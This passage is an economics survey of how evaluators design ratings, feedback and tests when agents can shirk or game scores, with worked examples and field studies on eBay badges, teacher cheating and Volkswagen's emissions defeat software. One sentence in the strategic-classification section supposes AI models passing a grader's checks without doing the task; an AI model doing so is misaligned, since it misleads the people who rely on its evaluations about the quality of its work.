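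These schemes rely on the audience forgetting earlier ratings. In the three-period example, an employer who still had the first rating could add half of it back to the second and recover both results exactly. Hörner and Lambert find that an evaluator who sees only one kind of result can do no better than full disclosure if the audience remembers every rating.

### Certifiers that charge a fee

So far the evaluator has cared only about effort, but the monopoly certifier in Albano and Lizzeri's (2001) *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* wants profit. A seller chooses the quality of its product, and only the seller knows how much that quality costs to produce. Buyers cannot check quality, so without a certifier they would pay nothing for it and the seller would provide none. With a certifier, quality rises but stays below the level that fully informed buyers would get. McClure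 (2015), in lecture slides with the same title, says quality falls short because the certifier takes part of what the seller would earn from improving it.

For example, suppose quality q costs q²/(2t), where t measures the seller's efficiency and is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. The efficient quality is t, but the certifier's most profitable policy leads to a quality of t²/2.

| Seller's efficiency | Efficient quality | Quality with the certifier |
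|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The certifier keeps inefficient sellers' quality low so that efficient sellers have less to gain from imitating them and will pay more for a good certificate. It can do this by publishing exact quality and charging a fee that rises from 0.38 for the lowest quality to 0.71 for the highest.

A certifier that must charge every seller the same fee can reach the same outcome as the rising fee, and flatten prices exactly as much, by sometimes hiding a product's quality. In the example, it charges 0.58 and publishes the lowest quality with probability 0.62 and the highest with probability 0.87. When it publishes nothing, buyers pay the average quality of the undisclosed products. A product worth 0.5 therefore sells for 0.71 on average, and one worth 2 sells for 1.88.

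A vague certificate may serve the same purpose as a graduated fee, so vagueness alone does not prove that a certifier is careless or corrupt. Pollrich and Strausz (2022), in *On the (ir)relevance of fee structures in certification*, show more generally that restricting a certifier's fees changes the market's transparency but not its efficiency. How much a certifier hides also depends on whether it has to motivate anyone. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) cites Lizzeri's earlier result that a monopoly certifier reveals almost nothing when quality is fixed in advance.

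### What the ratings depend on

All these schemes need an evaluator that can commit to what it will publish. Hörner and Lambert assume a benevolent evaluator and consider their model most relevant to public agencies that rate teachers or surgeons. Even commitment is not enough if agents can prove their own results. In the risky project, the bottom two results were pooled at a price of 0.5. An agent with the middle result, worth 1, would show it to the audience if it could. The audience would then know that agents who stay silent have the worst result, so the two results would no longer be pooled and the incentive would drop from 0.3 back to 0.1.

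The audience also has to understand the rule. If it takes the pooled rating to mean an average result and values it at 1 instead of the correct 0.5, the incentive falls to 0.2. If it values the rating at 0, the incentive rises to 0.4, but agents with the middle result get nothing for it.

Saeedi and Shourideh also require that a better result never earns a lower price. Without this requirement, an evaluator could sometimes get more effort. Suppose three equally likely results are worth 0, 1 and 1.2, and effort changes their probabilities by −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. The best rule that meets the requirement gives the top two results the same rating, and the incentive for effort is 0.11. If the evaluator instead rates half of the best results the same as the worst and the other half the same as the middle, the incentive rises to 0.13. But the best result then earns 0.73 on average and the middle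 one 1.07, so an agent would hide part of its success if it could, which is how Saeedi and Shourideh justify the requirement.

The hardest requirement to meet in practice may be that the evaluator knows how effort affects the spread of results. In two cells of the first table, pooling the wrong end makes the incentive negative, so the agent would rather not work at all. Full disclosure gives a positive incentive in every row, so an evaluator who is unsure which row applies has good reason to publish everything.

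### Evidence from badges and labels

Field studies have not directly tested these conditions on the spread of results, but several show that sellers respond to how coarse or strict a rating is. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) uses data from hundreds of product categories to study a change that made eBay's badge harder to get. The three results from the first example suggest who would gain and lose from such a change. If the badge covers the top two, sellers with a badge earn 1.5 and the rest earn 0. If it covers only the best, sellers with a badge earn 2 and the rest earn 0.5. The best sellers gain because the badge means more, the worst gain because they now share a category with decent sellers, and those in the middle lose.

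The effects on eBay fit this pattern. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that more new sellers entered the markets where the badge had become harder to get, until those markets settled. The newcomers included more very good and more very poor sellers than before. Average quality rose slightly, and some established sellers improved their service to keep the badge. Because the study compares categories that the same policy affected to different degrees, it is better evidence about the policy's relative effects than about its overall effect on eBay.

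A finer rating can lead some sellers to work harder and others to work less. Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, use a field experiment in which a large online marketplace added a certification level below its top one. The new level was less demanding and depended less on a seller's history. Good young sellers attracted more demand, raised their quality, and became more likely to reach the top level eventually. Some established sellers who found effort burdensome cut their effort and settled for the new level. A simple example of pooling shows why both responses can occur. When results worth 0 and 1 share a rating worth 0.5, a seller gains nothing by moving from 0 to 1 and loses 1.5 by falling from 2 to 1. Once the middle result has its own rating, the seller gains 1 by moving up from 0 and loses only 1 by falling from 2. Whether total effort rises depends on how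 many sellers respond in each way, and Hui and his co-authors find that it also depends on how much weight the requirements give to past performance.

A rating motivates people only if its audience believes it. Bai (2023), in *Melons as Lemons*, ran an experiment with watermelon sellers in a Chinese city, where buyers could not judge sweetness before they bought. She introduced labels for premium melons in 40 randomly chosen markets out of 60. Some sellers got ordinary stickers, which were easy to counterfeit, and others got a laser-cut mark. The laser mark helped buyers learn which sellers were reliable and gave those sellers a stronger reason to protect their reputation, and they provided better melons. The sellers chose which melons to label, so the experiment did not test an independent evaluator, but it does show how much a label's effect depends on the audience's willingness to revise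 its opinion.

Public ratings do not always leave the audience better off. Hörner and Lambert cite research by David Dranove and colleagues, who found that report cards on health care providers reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. They contrast it with work by Raj Chetty and colleagues, who concluded that the benefits of rating teachers by their pupils' progress outweighed the counterproductive behaviour the ratings encouraged.

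The choice of indicator matters as well as the number of grades. By 2016, eBay thought its badge relied too much on buyers' feedback. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (American Marketing Association, 2026) explains that a seller who had followed every rule could still lose the badge because of a courier strike. eBay removed most buyer reports from the criteria and relied more on records of what sellers did, such as how often they cancelled orders. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2025) finds that sellers improved on the listed measures, but that a clear threshold led them to do just enough to reach it, much as pupils stop at the pass mark when they can control their marks exactly.

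## Should the agent be told how it is doing?

A seller can do just enough to reach a threshold only if she knows how close she is. Many agents don't know how they are doing. A law firm associate may have little idea what the partners think of her work, and a student who has just sat an exam can only guess at the mark. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to tell the agent, as well as what to publish. Feedback often helps people do a job better, but most of the theory leaves out that benefit and covers how knowing her results changes an agent's willingness to work.

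### A bonus for two successes

*The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 2002) models an agent who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. Only the employer sees the results. The agent doesn't mind risk, but her pay cannot fall below zero, so the employer can reward her but not fine her.

Suppose first that the pay scheme is fixed, with the agent earning 0.2 for one success and 0.8 for two. Her chance of success in each of two periods equals her effort e, which costs her e²/2. If she hears nothing between the periods, she chooses an effort of 1/3 in both. If she learns the first result, she chooses 0.6 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, because those are the amounts a second-period success would add to her pay. Since she can adjust her effort, an early success is worth more to her, and her first-period effort rises to 0.36.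 Average total effort rises from 0.67 to 0.70.

With quadratic costs like these, Lizzeri and co-authors prove that feedback raises total effort whenever the second success pays a different amount from the first. A division manager who is judged on output and has no say over pay should therefore give feedback. But feedback also raises the company's average wage bill, which in the example goes from 0.18 to 0.23, or 28%, for about 6% more effort.

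The answer changes if the employer can also choose the pay scheme. Suppose that in each period, working costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 3/4, while idling costs nothing and succeeds with probability 1/4. The employer offers a bonus of 4 for two successes and nothing otherwise. An agent who gets no feedback is just willing to work in both periods, and the employer pays 2.25 on average.

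If the employer reveals the first result, the agent learns a quarter of the time that she has failed. She can then no longer earn the bonus, so she stops working. The employer still pays 2.25 on average but gets only 1.75 periods of work instead of 2. To keep her working after a failure, the employer has to reward single successes as well. The cheapest scheme that keeps her working in both periods pays 2 for each success, which costs 3 on average.

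Lizzeri and colleagues show that, for a wide class of cost functions, an employer who designs the pay scheme can get any given amount of expected effort for less money by withholding feedback. An uninformed agent will work if the pay makes effort worthwhile on average across the possible first results, whereas an informed agent's pay must make effort worthwhile after each of them.

Information about ability is an exception. In a version of the model where some agents' effort is worth more to the employer, the employer should tell agents how able they are, but still not whether they have succeeded so far. Able agents then work harder, and those whose effort is worth little can stop.

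### Feedback between rivals

When two workers compete for one promotion, each also learns something about the other from a review. *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (Ederer, 2010) studies a contest in which the prize goes to whoever produces more over two periods. The employer can announce the gap in their output after the first period, and Ederer separates three effects of announcing it.

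The announcement tells the workers their position, which he calls the evaluation effect. Suppose a unit of effort raises a worker's chance of promotion by 0.5 if the contest is close and by 0.1 if one worker is well ahead, and the two are equally likely. If effort costs a²/2, both workers choose 0.5 in a close contest and 0.1 in a lopsided one. Without an announcement they choose 0.3, so average effort is the same either way. This equality depends on the cost function. If effort costs a³/3, so that the burden of extra effort grows faster, average effort is 0.51 with the announcement and 0.55 without it.

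They also learn how productive they are, which matters when effort produces more for abler workers. Suppose output is ability times effort, ability is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and each worker's effort equals her estimate of her ability. If nobody knows their ability, everyone chooses an effort of 2 and average output is 4. If everyone knows, the less able produce 1 and the more able produce 9, for an average of 5. Average effort is still 2, but the less able work less and the more able work more, which raises output because the more able produce more per unit of effort. Ederer calls this the motivation effect.

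The third effect is that both workers have an extra reason to work hard before the review, because a worker who gets ahead in the first period makes her rival doubt his own ability and ease off. As with career concerns, neither is fooled by the other's extra effort in equilibrium.

The better policy depends on the relative size of these effects. In Ederer's numerical example with normally distributed noise, a worker far ahead at half-time chooses an effort of about 12, one equally far behind chooses about 5, and feedback raises total output. When he halves the variance of ability, feedback lowers total output because the workers have less to learn about their productivity.

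All this assumes that the employer commits to its policy in advance. If it were free to lie, it would announce a close contest every time, and the workers would ignore the announcement. If it could stay silent but not lie, it would end up revealing everything, because the workers would take silence to mean that the contest was lopsided.

### Good news within limits

In many jobs the agent has to meet a standard instead of beating a rival. Hansen (2010), in *The Benefits of Limited Feedback in Organizations*, considers a worker whose employer will keep her after two periods only if its estimate of her ability is above a bar. Outside firms see none of her results, so being kept is worth the same to her however far above the bar she is. Her second-period effort is highest if she believes she is right at the bar, and falls the further above or below it she believes she is.

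Feedback makes this effort vary, which raises the average effort cost even when average effort stays the same. In the half-time example above, the worker who is told nothing bears an effort cost of 0.045. The worker who is told the gap bears either 0.125 or 0.005, an average of 0.065, because working harder raises the cost by more than easing off lowers it.

Hansen also finds that feedback can help by making a worker try harder before she receives it. If the employer has told her that she is comfortably above the bar, it expects her to coast, so it attributes more of her next result to talent. A better first result therefore lowers the effort the employer will expect later, which gives her a reason to work harder in the first period. But if she is below the bar, a slightly better result would bring her closer to it, where the employer expects the most effort, so the possibility of bad news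 weakens her motive to work in the first period.

Hansen concludes that, if workers would otherwise do too little in the first period, the best policy is to reveal results within a limited band above the bar and give everyone else the same uninformative message. Very good results, bad results and results right at the bar stay hidden, because revealing them would change second-period effort a great deal but do little to encourage work beforehand. An employer that cared only about effort, and not about the burden on workers, would reveal every result above the bar.

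Real appraisals are often vague. Hansen describes a service firm with a five-point scale where half of the staff received the second-best rating and only 1% received one of the two worst. He argues that such patterns need not indicate bad management. But they are weak evidence for his policy, because supervisors also give workers higher ratings than they report to independent researchers, and his model does not allow the employer to deceive anyone.

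### Why self-knowledge can make bonuses dearer

A firm that pays bonuses cannot hide all information about their performance from its workers, because a worker who receives a bonus learns that she did well. Ostrizek (2019) asks in *Vague by Design* how a firm should evaluate workers when they learn about their own ability from their pay.

Suppose a worker produces high-quality work with probability 0.2 if she is idle. Effort costs her 1 and raises this probability to 0.4 if she has low ability and to 0.8 if she has high ability. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she doesn't mind risk and her pay cannot fall below zero.

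| What the worker believes | Effect of effort on her chance of success | Bonus needed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abilities equally likely | 0.4 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Certainly low ability | 0.2 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Certainly high ability | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

If half of the workers learn they have low ability and the other half learn they have high ability, average pay rises from 1.50 to 1.67. Confident workers need a smaller bonus, but this saves less than the extra amount needed to motivate discouraged workers.

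This conflicts with the advice to tell agents how able they are because the employers in the two models want different things from less able agents. In the model by Lizzeri and co-authors, the employer gains when these agents stop working. Ostrizek's firm wants high effort from everyone, so it has to pay more to overcome the discouragement of the less able.

Ostrizek's solution for the early part of a job is a noisy, tough evaluation. Poor work never earns a bonus, and good work sometimes fails to earn one. In the example, a worker who put in effort but got no bonus would put her chance of having high ability at 25% if the evaluation were exact, but at 39% if the firm overlooked one good result in three, since she might just have been unlucky. The higher estimate makes her cheaper to motivate next time. The firm has to pay more now, however, because his workers do dislike risk and a rarer,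 larger bonus exposes them to more of it.

Tough evaluation also helps keep workers who overrate themselves optimistic, which is profitable for the firm. For those who underrate themselves, the firm should either evaluate exactly, so that they correct their view of themselves, or be lenient. Ostrizek's argument requires that the firm pay workers as they go. If it could keep a secret record and pay them at the end, it would do best to measure everything exactly and tell them nothing until then.

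### Silence first, then immediate feedback

Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study an employer who chooses both rewards and feedback over a longer job. The employer has only an all-or-nothing measure of performance. For example, an associate at a professional firm may at some point do something that convinces the partners she deserves promotion. This can happen only once, and only the partners know when it has. The firm benefits from all her work, including what she does afterwards, but it can base a reward only on that success.

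An associate who learns that she has succeeded has nothing more to gain and stops working. If she isn't told, she keeps working for longer, but her motive is weaker because she may already have succeeded, in which case further work would earn her nothing.

Suppose a month of the agent's effort is worth 1 to the firm and costs her 0.25. Success arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 per month of work, and any deadline is a long way off. With immediate feedback, a reward of 2.5 is enough, because 0.1 × 2.5 just covers her monthly cost. But after 11 months of work without feedback, there is a two-thirds chance that she has already succeeded. Another month's effort can matter only in the remaining third of cases, so the reward has to be three times as large, or 7.5.

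The best policy combines the two. The firm says nothing for 11 months and promises 7.5 for a success during that time. It then tells her whether she has succeeded. If she hasn't, she carries on with immediate feedback and a reward of 2.5.

| Policy | Average months of work | Average reward paid | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback throughout | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Silence throughout, with the best end date | 13.9 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
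| Silence for 11 months, then immediate feedback | 14.3 | 5.8 | 8.5 |

The firm should stay silent at the start because of an effect Ely and colleagues call backward compounding. The longer the silence lasts, the larger the reward the firm must offer at the end of it. If earlier successes earned less, the associate would pause and save her effort for the better-paid months, so the firm has to raise all the earlier rewards as well. Raising them is expensive late in the job, because she has probably already earned one, but at the start there are hardly any to raise.

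The silent phase is shorter when effort is more costly. If a month of work costs the associate 0.4 instead of 0.25, the phase shrinks to about 4 months, and at 0.5 it disappears. Immediate feedback always comes at the end, because it gets work at the lowest cost per month.

The two-phase rule is still best for the firm if the associate sometimes finds out about her success on her own, though the firm then gains less from it. But if the firm can record any number of successes at no cost, Ely and colleagues find that it should instead keep her fully informed and reward each one. If monitoring is expensive enough, repeated periods of silence are better than full disclosure.

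Competition changes the result too. In *Optimal feedback in contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023), contestants always know about their own successes. At the end of each fixed cycle, those who have succeeded share the prize equally. If nobody has, the organiser tells them so and the contest starts again.

David Maister, who studied professional partnerships, observed that partners often withhold information from associates to prolong their trial period. He advised against this because it can discourage the strongest associates. Ely and colleagues account for a version of this drawback, in the form of the larger reward, and find that withholding some information can still be worthwhile.

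### What happened when people were told

A high school told its students, for one year only, whether they were above or below the class average and by how much. Azmat and Iriberri (2010) compared that year's grades with those from other years. Grades rose by 5%, among both weak and strong students, and the effect disappeared when the school stopped providing the information. The same students also did better in national exams marked by outsiders, so the rise cannot be due to teachers grading more generously.

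This is good evidence that feedback can raise performance under a fixed reward scheme, but it does not show that the mechanism described by Lizzeri and co-authors was the cause. The students were rewarded for their own marks, not their rank, and the new information was about how they compared with others. They may simply have cared about the comparison, a motive the models leave out.

Design contests come closer to Ederer's setting. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) studies 4,294 online contests in which businesses offered a prize, $295 on average, for the best logo. A typical contest drew 37 designers and 116 designs. The sponsor could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest, and designers could see their own ratings and the overall distribution.

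Ratings helped designers improve. Gross compared people whose first designs received the same rating, only some of whom saw the rating before submitting a second design.

| Rating of first design | Second design rated higher, first rating not yet seen | Second design rated higher, first rating seen |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 26% | 51% |
| Two stars | 27% | 41% |
| Three stars | 17% | 26% |
| Four stars | 6% | 11% |

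The timing of feedback wasn't randomly assigned, and designers who wait for a rating may differ from those who don't. Gross therefore also compared successive designs by the same person and found similar improvements when encouraging feedback arrived between them.

Ratings also drove people away. About 70% of designers whose first rating was one star submitted nothing more to that contest, compared with 39% of those who began with four or five stars. Designers were least likely to quit when their estimated chance of winning was about a half, and most likely to quit when it was close to zero or one. Ederer's evaluation effect predicts this pattern. Strong competition made even highly rated designers more likely to leave.

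To compare these effects, Gross estimated designers' costs and simulated contests under different policies. Rating every design produced 5.5 times as many five-star designs as rating none. The increase was marginal when ratings could affect only who stayed, and almost ninefold when they could only help designers improve their work. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from guidance, which AI developers also get when they adjust a model after each benchmark score. Private ratings did better still, because they guided designers without showing them how strong their rivals were. These figures depend on his model of how designers decide when to stop.

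*Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* reports an experiment with six logo contests, each a week long, in which the organisers gave daily feedback that was either informative or random, or gave none. Informative feedback was associated with more participation and better entries on average, which supports the importance of guidance.

Laboratory evidence on position is more mixed. Gross cites an experiment by Ederer and Ernst Fehr in which second-round effort fell as the announced gap between two contestants grew. In another, by Tor Eriksson and colleagues, a running leaderboard did not significantly change how many maths problems people attempted, but those behind made more mistakes, perhaps because they took more risks to catch up.

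None of these studies let the evaluator redesign the rewards to suit the feedback, so they do not test whether an uninformed agent is cheaper to motivate. They also do not test Hansen's band of good news or Ostrizek's tough evaluations. Ely and colleagues suggest using personnel records to test their theory. If firms use a silent phase, early promotions should bunch at its end, and the associates promoted then should receive larger raises or better opportunities than those promoted later. Some large firms do reward faster promotion more generously, but other theories also predict this, so bunching would be stronger evidence.

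## What happens when the agent can raise its score without doing better?

In most of the models so far, an agent could get a better rating only by doing better work. But a teacher can also drill her class on likely exam questions, and a bank can make its balance sheet look better just before the reporting date. The evaluator has to decide how much to rely on a score that people are trying to influence.

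### Work that nobody measures

Standard theory predicts performance pay wherever an employer can measure results, yet many employees receive a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by noting that most jobs contain several tasks, only some of which employers can measure. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the exam tests.

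Suppose a teacher is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between basic skills and creative thinking. The value of her day is the square root of (hours on basic skills × hours on creative thinking), so neither kind of teaching is worth anything without the other. The school asks for four hours of each, which gives a value of 4. It then adds a bonus of 1 for each hour's worth of progress in basic skills. If working t hours costs her (t − 8)²/2, she now works nine hours, all on basic skills, and the value of her day drops to zero.

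A much smaller bonus would have the same effect, because every hour of creative teaching would still cost her some money. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this, even if the agent does not mind risk. In the one-task model, weak incentives made sense only because the agent disliked risk.

The example is extreme because an hour of one task fully replaces an hour of the other. More generally, let k measure how much work on one task adds to the burden of extra work on the other. Let a unit of basic skills be worth 1 and a unit of creative teaching be worth v. If costs are quadratic and the teacher enjoys creative work enough to do some of it unpaid, the best bonus for basic skills is

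α = (1 − kv) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²)).

With v = 1 and rσ² = 1, the bonus is 0.5 when the tasks don't affect each other, as in the one-task model. It falls to 0.29 when work on one task leaves her less energy for the other (k = 0.5) and rises to 0.86 when it makes the other easier (k = −0.5). At k = 0.5, the formula gives a negative bonus if creative teaching is worth more than twice as much as basic skills.

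An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. They also cite two patterns among firms that fit the theory. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit performance pay. Franchisees have a reason to look after their outlet because they own its long-term value, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. However, the firms chose these arrangements themselves and may have had other reasons. AI developers have a similar incentive to neglect what users need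 when a benchmark doesn't cover it.

### How much weight to give data that people can game

Gaming can also make the score less informative. In Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, agents differ in their true quality q and in their skill at gaming, g. For example, websites differ in how useful they are and in how good their owners are at search engine optimisation. A search engine sees data x about each site and ranks it by βx, where β is the weight it gives the data. Site owners game more when the data count for more, so

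x = q + βg.

Suppose q and g are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and both are measured from their averages. The search engine's estimate of quality then misses by

β(q + βg) − q = −(1 − β)q + β²g,

and the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The term (1 − β)² comes from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The term β⁴ comes from gaming, and it grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages gaming and lets more of it into the estimate.

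| How the evaluator chooses the weight | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits it to data from before anyone gamed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refits it until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Before anyone games the score, x equals q, so a weight of 1 looks perfect. Once the evaluator uses that rule, the error is 1, the same as if the evaluator had ignored the data.

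An evaluator who notices the problem can refit the rule. The best weight for data that agents produced under a weight of β is 1/(1 + β²), so the evaluator lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5. Agents then game less, the data improve, and the next refit raises the weight to 0.8. Later refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data agents produce under it.

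The evaluator can do better still by deliberately giving the data too little weight. At a weight of 0.68 it makes the best use of x, and the whole error of 0.32 comes from information that x doesn't contain. At 0.59 there is less gaming, so x is more informative and this part of the error falls to 0.26, while underweighting x adds only 0.03. Frankel and Kartik prove that a small reduction from the self-consistent weight always helps. Because the evaluator starts from the best use of the data, a slight departure adds almost no error, and the reduction in gaming lowers the error by more.

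This works only if the evaluator can commit to the rule. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for the data is 0.74, and an evaluator who was free to change the rule would switch to it. Agents who expect the change will game more from the start, which brings the weight back to 0.68. Competition can also prevent commitment. A bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to its rivals, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the self-consistent weight. They suggest that a government could improve on it.

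The damage comes from differences in gaming skill. If every site owner were equally good at gaming, the search engine could subtract the same amount from every score, just as employers in the career model subtract the effort they expect. The damage can be much greater when low-quality agents are the keenest to game, as when sellers who cut corners also buy fake reviews. In the worst case that Frankel and Kartik find, the self-consistent rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect. The advice may reverse if the evaluator also values gaming skill. For instance, a college might want students who are good at preparing for tests because they may do well in its own courses.

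### Teachers who changed the answers

The model predicts that raising the stakes of a test will produce more gaming, and that some people will game much more than others. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for both patterns in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000.

Their method combines two kinds of evidence. If a teacher cheats, the class should show an unusually large gain one year and an unusually small one the next, since the pupils didn't learn anything extra. Its answers should also show odd patterns, such as many pupils in a weak class giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions. Each sign has innocent explanations, but the two rarely occur together in honest classes. In one suspicious class, scores rose by 1.7 years' worth of progress in a single year and then fell.

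Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method misses subtler help such as extra time, and it failed to detect many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered. The city let them retest some classes under supervision, and scores fell sharply in the suspected classes while other classes kept their gains. This is strong evidence that the method identifies cheating and not just good teaching.

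The timing links the cheating to incentives. From 1996, new leadership made the tests matter much more, especially for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones, which is hard to explain by a general decline in honesty. Cheating was also rarer in classes where a larger share of pupils' scores didn't count, and where it was harder to do, as in mixed-grade classes whose pupils sat two different exams.

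Because most teachers did not cheat, the city could not correct the scores by subtracting the same number of points from every class. A large gain could have come from excellent teaching or from altered answer sheets.

### Combining several measures into one score

Evaluators often have several measures, some easier to game than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) considers an agency that combines them into a single score, such as a credit score. Borrowers can improve their record of card use by spreading their spending over several cards, which does not make them more likely to repay. They can do much less to change the length of their credit history.

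Suppose a borrower's card use would reveal her reliability exactly if nobody gamed it. Borrowers cannot game the length of their credit history, but it reveals reliability with some noise. Reliability, gaming skill and the noise are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Weight on card use | Weight on history | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
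| The lender sees both measures | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| The lender sees only the agency's best score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| The lender commits to a decision rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The agency discourages gaming by giving card use less weight than a lender who saw both measures would. It gives the history more weight so that the score stays correct on average and the lender has no reason to adjust it.

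Hiding the separate measures from the lender solves part of its commitment problem. If the lender could see that people were gaming their card use less, it would rely on card use more, and the gaming would return. A lender that sees only a single score cannot tell how much of it came from card use. The score must combine at least two measures, because the lender could simply rescale a score based on one.

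Ball finds that a measure should lose more weight when people differ more in their ability to game it. More surprisingly, a measure should also lose more weight when it would be more informative without gaming. The lender is most tempted to rely on such a measure, so borrowers have the most to gain from distorting it.

Daniel Björkegren and colleagues estimated how people would manipulate a decision rule and built a new rule to allow for it. In their field experiment, the new rule did better than one that ignored manipulation. The new rule corresponds to the bottom row of the table, so the experiment does not test whether hiding the separate measures from the decision-maker would help.

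### Raising the pass mark

Many tests lead to a decision to approve or reject. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies such tests when the agent can falsify their inputs at a cost. Its main example is a carmaker whose vehicles must meet an emissions standard. The regulator wants to approve every car that meets the standard and no others.

Suppose the true standard is 0, higher numbers mean cleaner cars, and approval is worth 1 to the carmaker. Making a car look cleaner by a distance d costs 2d/(1 + d). If the regulator sets the pass mark at 0, the maker of any car between −1 and 0 can falsify its way to approval for less than approval is worth. If the regulator raises the mark to 1, falsifying from below 0 costs more than 1, so no car that fails the true standard gets through. Cars between 0 and 1 meet the true standard but miss the pass mark, so their makers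 falsify the remaining distance, because doing so costs less than approval is worth.

The regulator now makes no mistakes, but only because some makers of acceptable cars cheat to pass. If nobody could cheat, a pass mark of 1 would reject many acceptable cars. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this cheating productive falsification and prove that an optimal test has to rely on it.

This works less well when falsification costs less. Suppose it costs 1.3d/(1 + d) and the cleanest possible car is a 2. Making a car from just below 0 look like a 2 then costs only 0.87, so even the highest pass mark would not deter it. The best test still sets the mark at 2, but it also gives cars that fall just short of the true standard a 0.13 chance of approval if their makers don't falsify. Falsifying would raise that chance by 0.87, no more than it costs. If the cost falls to d/(1 + d), and cars are spread evenly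 between −3 and 2, the regulator also has to reject one in five complying cars to keep the dirtiest cars out.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of falsifying emissions tests on its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

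A higher pass mark would probably have done little to stop this. In the model, a bigger lie costs more, but once Volkswagen had software that could recognise a test, passing a somewhat stricter one might have cost little more. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when falsification costs nothing, a test is useless unless the evaluator can detect the falsification. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not switch on the full emissions controls.

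### When people can either game or improve

A pass mark of 1 would be a mistake if carmakers responded by making cleaner cars. Suppose real improvement also costs 2d/(1 + d). With the mark at the true standard, makers of cars between −1 and 0 would clean them up, and the regulator would be right to approve them. With the mark at 1, improving those cars would cost more than approval is worth, so their makers wouldn't improve them. Makers of cars between 0 and 1 would pay for improvements the regulator doesn't need.

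Qiu and Shan (2025) find the same contrast in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, where an agent has to pass two tests. The tests should be stricter than the true criteria if agents can only manipulate their results, and should match the criteria if agents can only make real improvements.

The best timing of the tests also depends on whether agents improve or manipulate. A bank that faces a liquidity test and later a leverage test can buy liquid assets for the first and sell them before the second. Holding both tests at once prevents this, and it is the right choice when agents improve, because everyone who passes then really meets both criteria. When agents manipulate, Qiu and Shan recommend holding the tests one after the other in a fixed order. The strict tests already keep out unqualified agents, and testing in sequence, which is easier to pass, lets more of the qualified ones through.

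People can often raise a score either by improving or by gaming the measure. Computer scientists study this choice as strategic classification, in which people change their features to suit a decision rule. A job applicant might learn a new skill or merely add it to her CV. In a single test, she will choose whichever takes less effort to reach the threshold. Gaming usually takes less effort, and when it does, changing the threshold cannot make her improve. AI models can face the same choice when passing a grader's checks is easier than doing the task.

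Repeated tests can change the calculation because real skills last. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, assume that the agent keeps a fraction of her skill from one test to the next, whereas she has to repeat any gaming from scratch. A point of skill gained today therefore saves her some work later. Its true cost is

cost of improving × (1 − patience × retention),

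where patience is the value she places on the next period relative to this one.

Suppose a point of improvement takes 2 units of effort and a point of gaming takes 1. If the agent's patience is 0.9 and she retains 80% of her skill, the effective effort for a point of improvement is 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.56, so improvement can be the better choice. If she retains only 40%, the effective effort is 1.28, and no sequence of tests will stop her from gaming.

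Even when improving takes less effort than gaming in the long run, the thresholds have to be set well. If a threshold is very high, the agent games it or gives up, because maintaining that much skill takes more effort than the reward is worth. A very low threshold can also lead to gaming if passing brings better opportunities to learn, such as more attention from a teacher, because the agent can game part of the gap and rely on those opportunities to raise her skill later. Huang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen series of rising thresholds can lead an agent to any level of skill without gaming. The result assumes that people plan far ahead, which real candidates may not do.

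### Ratings that discourage window dressing

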